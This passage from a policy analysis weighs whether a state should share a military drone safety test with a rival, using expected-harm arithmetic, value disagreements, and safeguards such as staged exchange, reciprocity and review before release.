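Most of the average harm per accident in the example comes from the chance, assumed to be one in 1,000, that an accident starts a war. If the chance is one in 10,000, the average harm falls from 100 units to 28, and sharing breaks even when each extra drone adds 0.014 units of harm a month. If it is one in 100, the average harm rises to 820 units and the break-even level to 0.41, about 30 times as high. Nobody has seen enough accidents between rivals to know which of the three chances is closest to the truth.

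The chance of war also affects the expected harm from the extra drones. If worse relations doubled both the chance that an accident starts a war and the chance of war for any other reason, the monthly benefit in the basic example would rise from 10 units to 18, and the expected harm from the 200 drones from 10 to 20. The two changes nearly cancel out, but only if the official assumes the same state of relations in both estimates. If the official assumes a crisis when estimating accidents but calm when estimating the harm from the drones, almost any offer will look good.

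People who agree on every probability can still disagree about values. Suppose each accident also does 50 units of harm to fishermen and others from third countries. A minister who counts that harm fully would share as long as each extra drone did less than 0.075 units of harm a month, while one who counts only harm to citizens would share only below 0.05. Officials also differ on how much they value a lead. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to Reuters. Someone with that view will count anything that helps a rival catch up as a large harm.

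The calculation also leaves out that a sharer can't take knowledge back. Suppose each extra drone will do the sharer either 0.03 or 0.07 units of harm a month, both equally likely, and the sharer will learn which in a year. The average is 0.05, so sharing today just breaks even. If the sharer instead waits a year and shares only if the figure is 0.03, it has a half chance of gaining 4 units a month for the remaining 12 months of its lead, so waiting gains it 24 units on average. Thurnherr describes a related problem, that an institute may find it harder to correct a strategy after sharing it with others.

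Waiting also risks irreversible harm, because an accident could start a war during that year. And waiting makes little sense for a hotline, which either government can stop using.

### Safeguards that change the terms

**Staged exchange** lets the sharer see how the rival responds before giving away much. The sharer could first provide an outline of the fog test, then watch whether the rival grounds its drones in bad weather or orders more of them. Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader might share all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular discoveries on a schedule. The rival is closer to making older discoveries itself, so sharing them carries less risk but also prevents fewer accidents.

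**Reciprocity** adds a benefit for the side that shares. If the rival's accident reports were worth 3 units a month, they would turn the 2-unit loss on target recognition into a gain of 1. Timing also matters, because a single large payment won't keep a rival out of a race. Stafford and Trager point out that the rival can take the money and keep racing. A test method handed over all at once has the same weakness, whereas accident reports are sent over time, so either side can stop sending them if the other does.

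**Publishing the method to everyone** makes adoption more likely, because a rival has less reason to fear a backdoor in software that anyone can examine. It could also make other countries' drones safer. But the sharer has to count the extra weapons of every army that uses the method, not just one rival's.

Shevlane and Dafoe list several things researchers can release separately: basic insights, detailed results, code, data, trained models and easy-to-use tools. Code helps less capable groups most, because more capable ones can rebuild it from the paper. Researchers could, for example, publish a warning that certain classifiers stay confident in fog even when they are wrong, but withhold their labelled images and corrected simulation.

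**Review before release** reduces the loss from leaks. The reviewers should include both people who might have to fight the drones and people who study accidents, so that neither group decides alone. In the earlier example, sharing was worth 18 units, given a loss of 30 units from the leak and an even chance of adoption. A review that halved that loss would raise the value of sharing to 33. But if the review took six months, the sharer's lead would shrink from 24 months to 18 and sharing would be worth only 21, so the delay would cancel most of the review's benefit.
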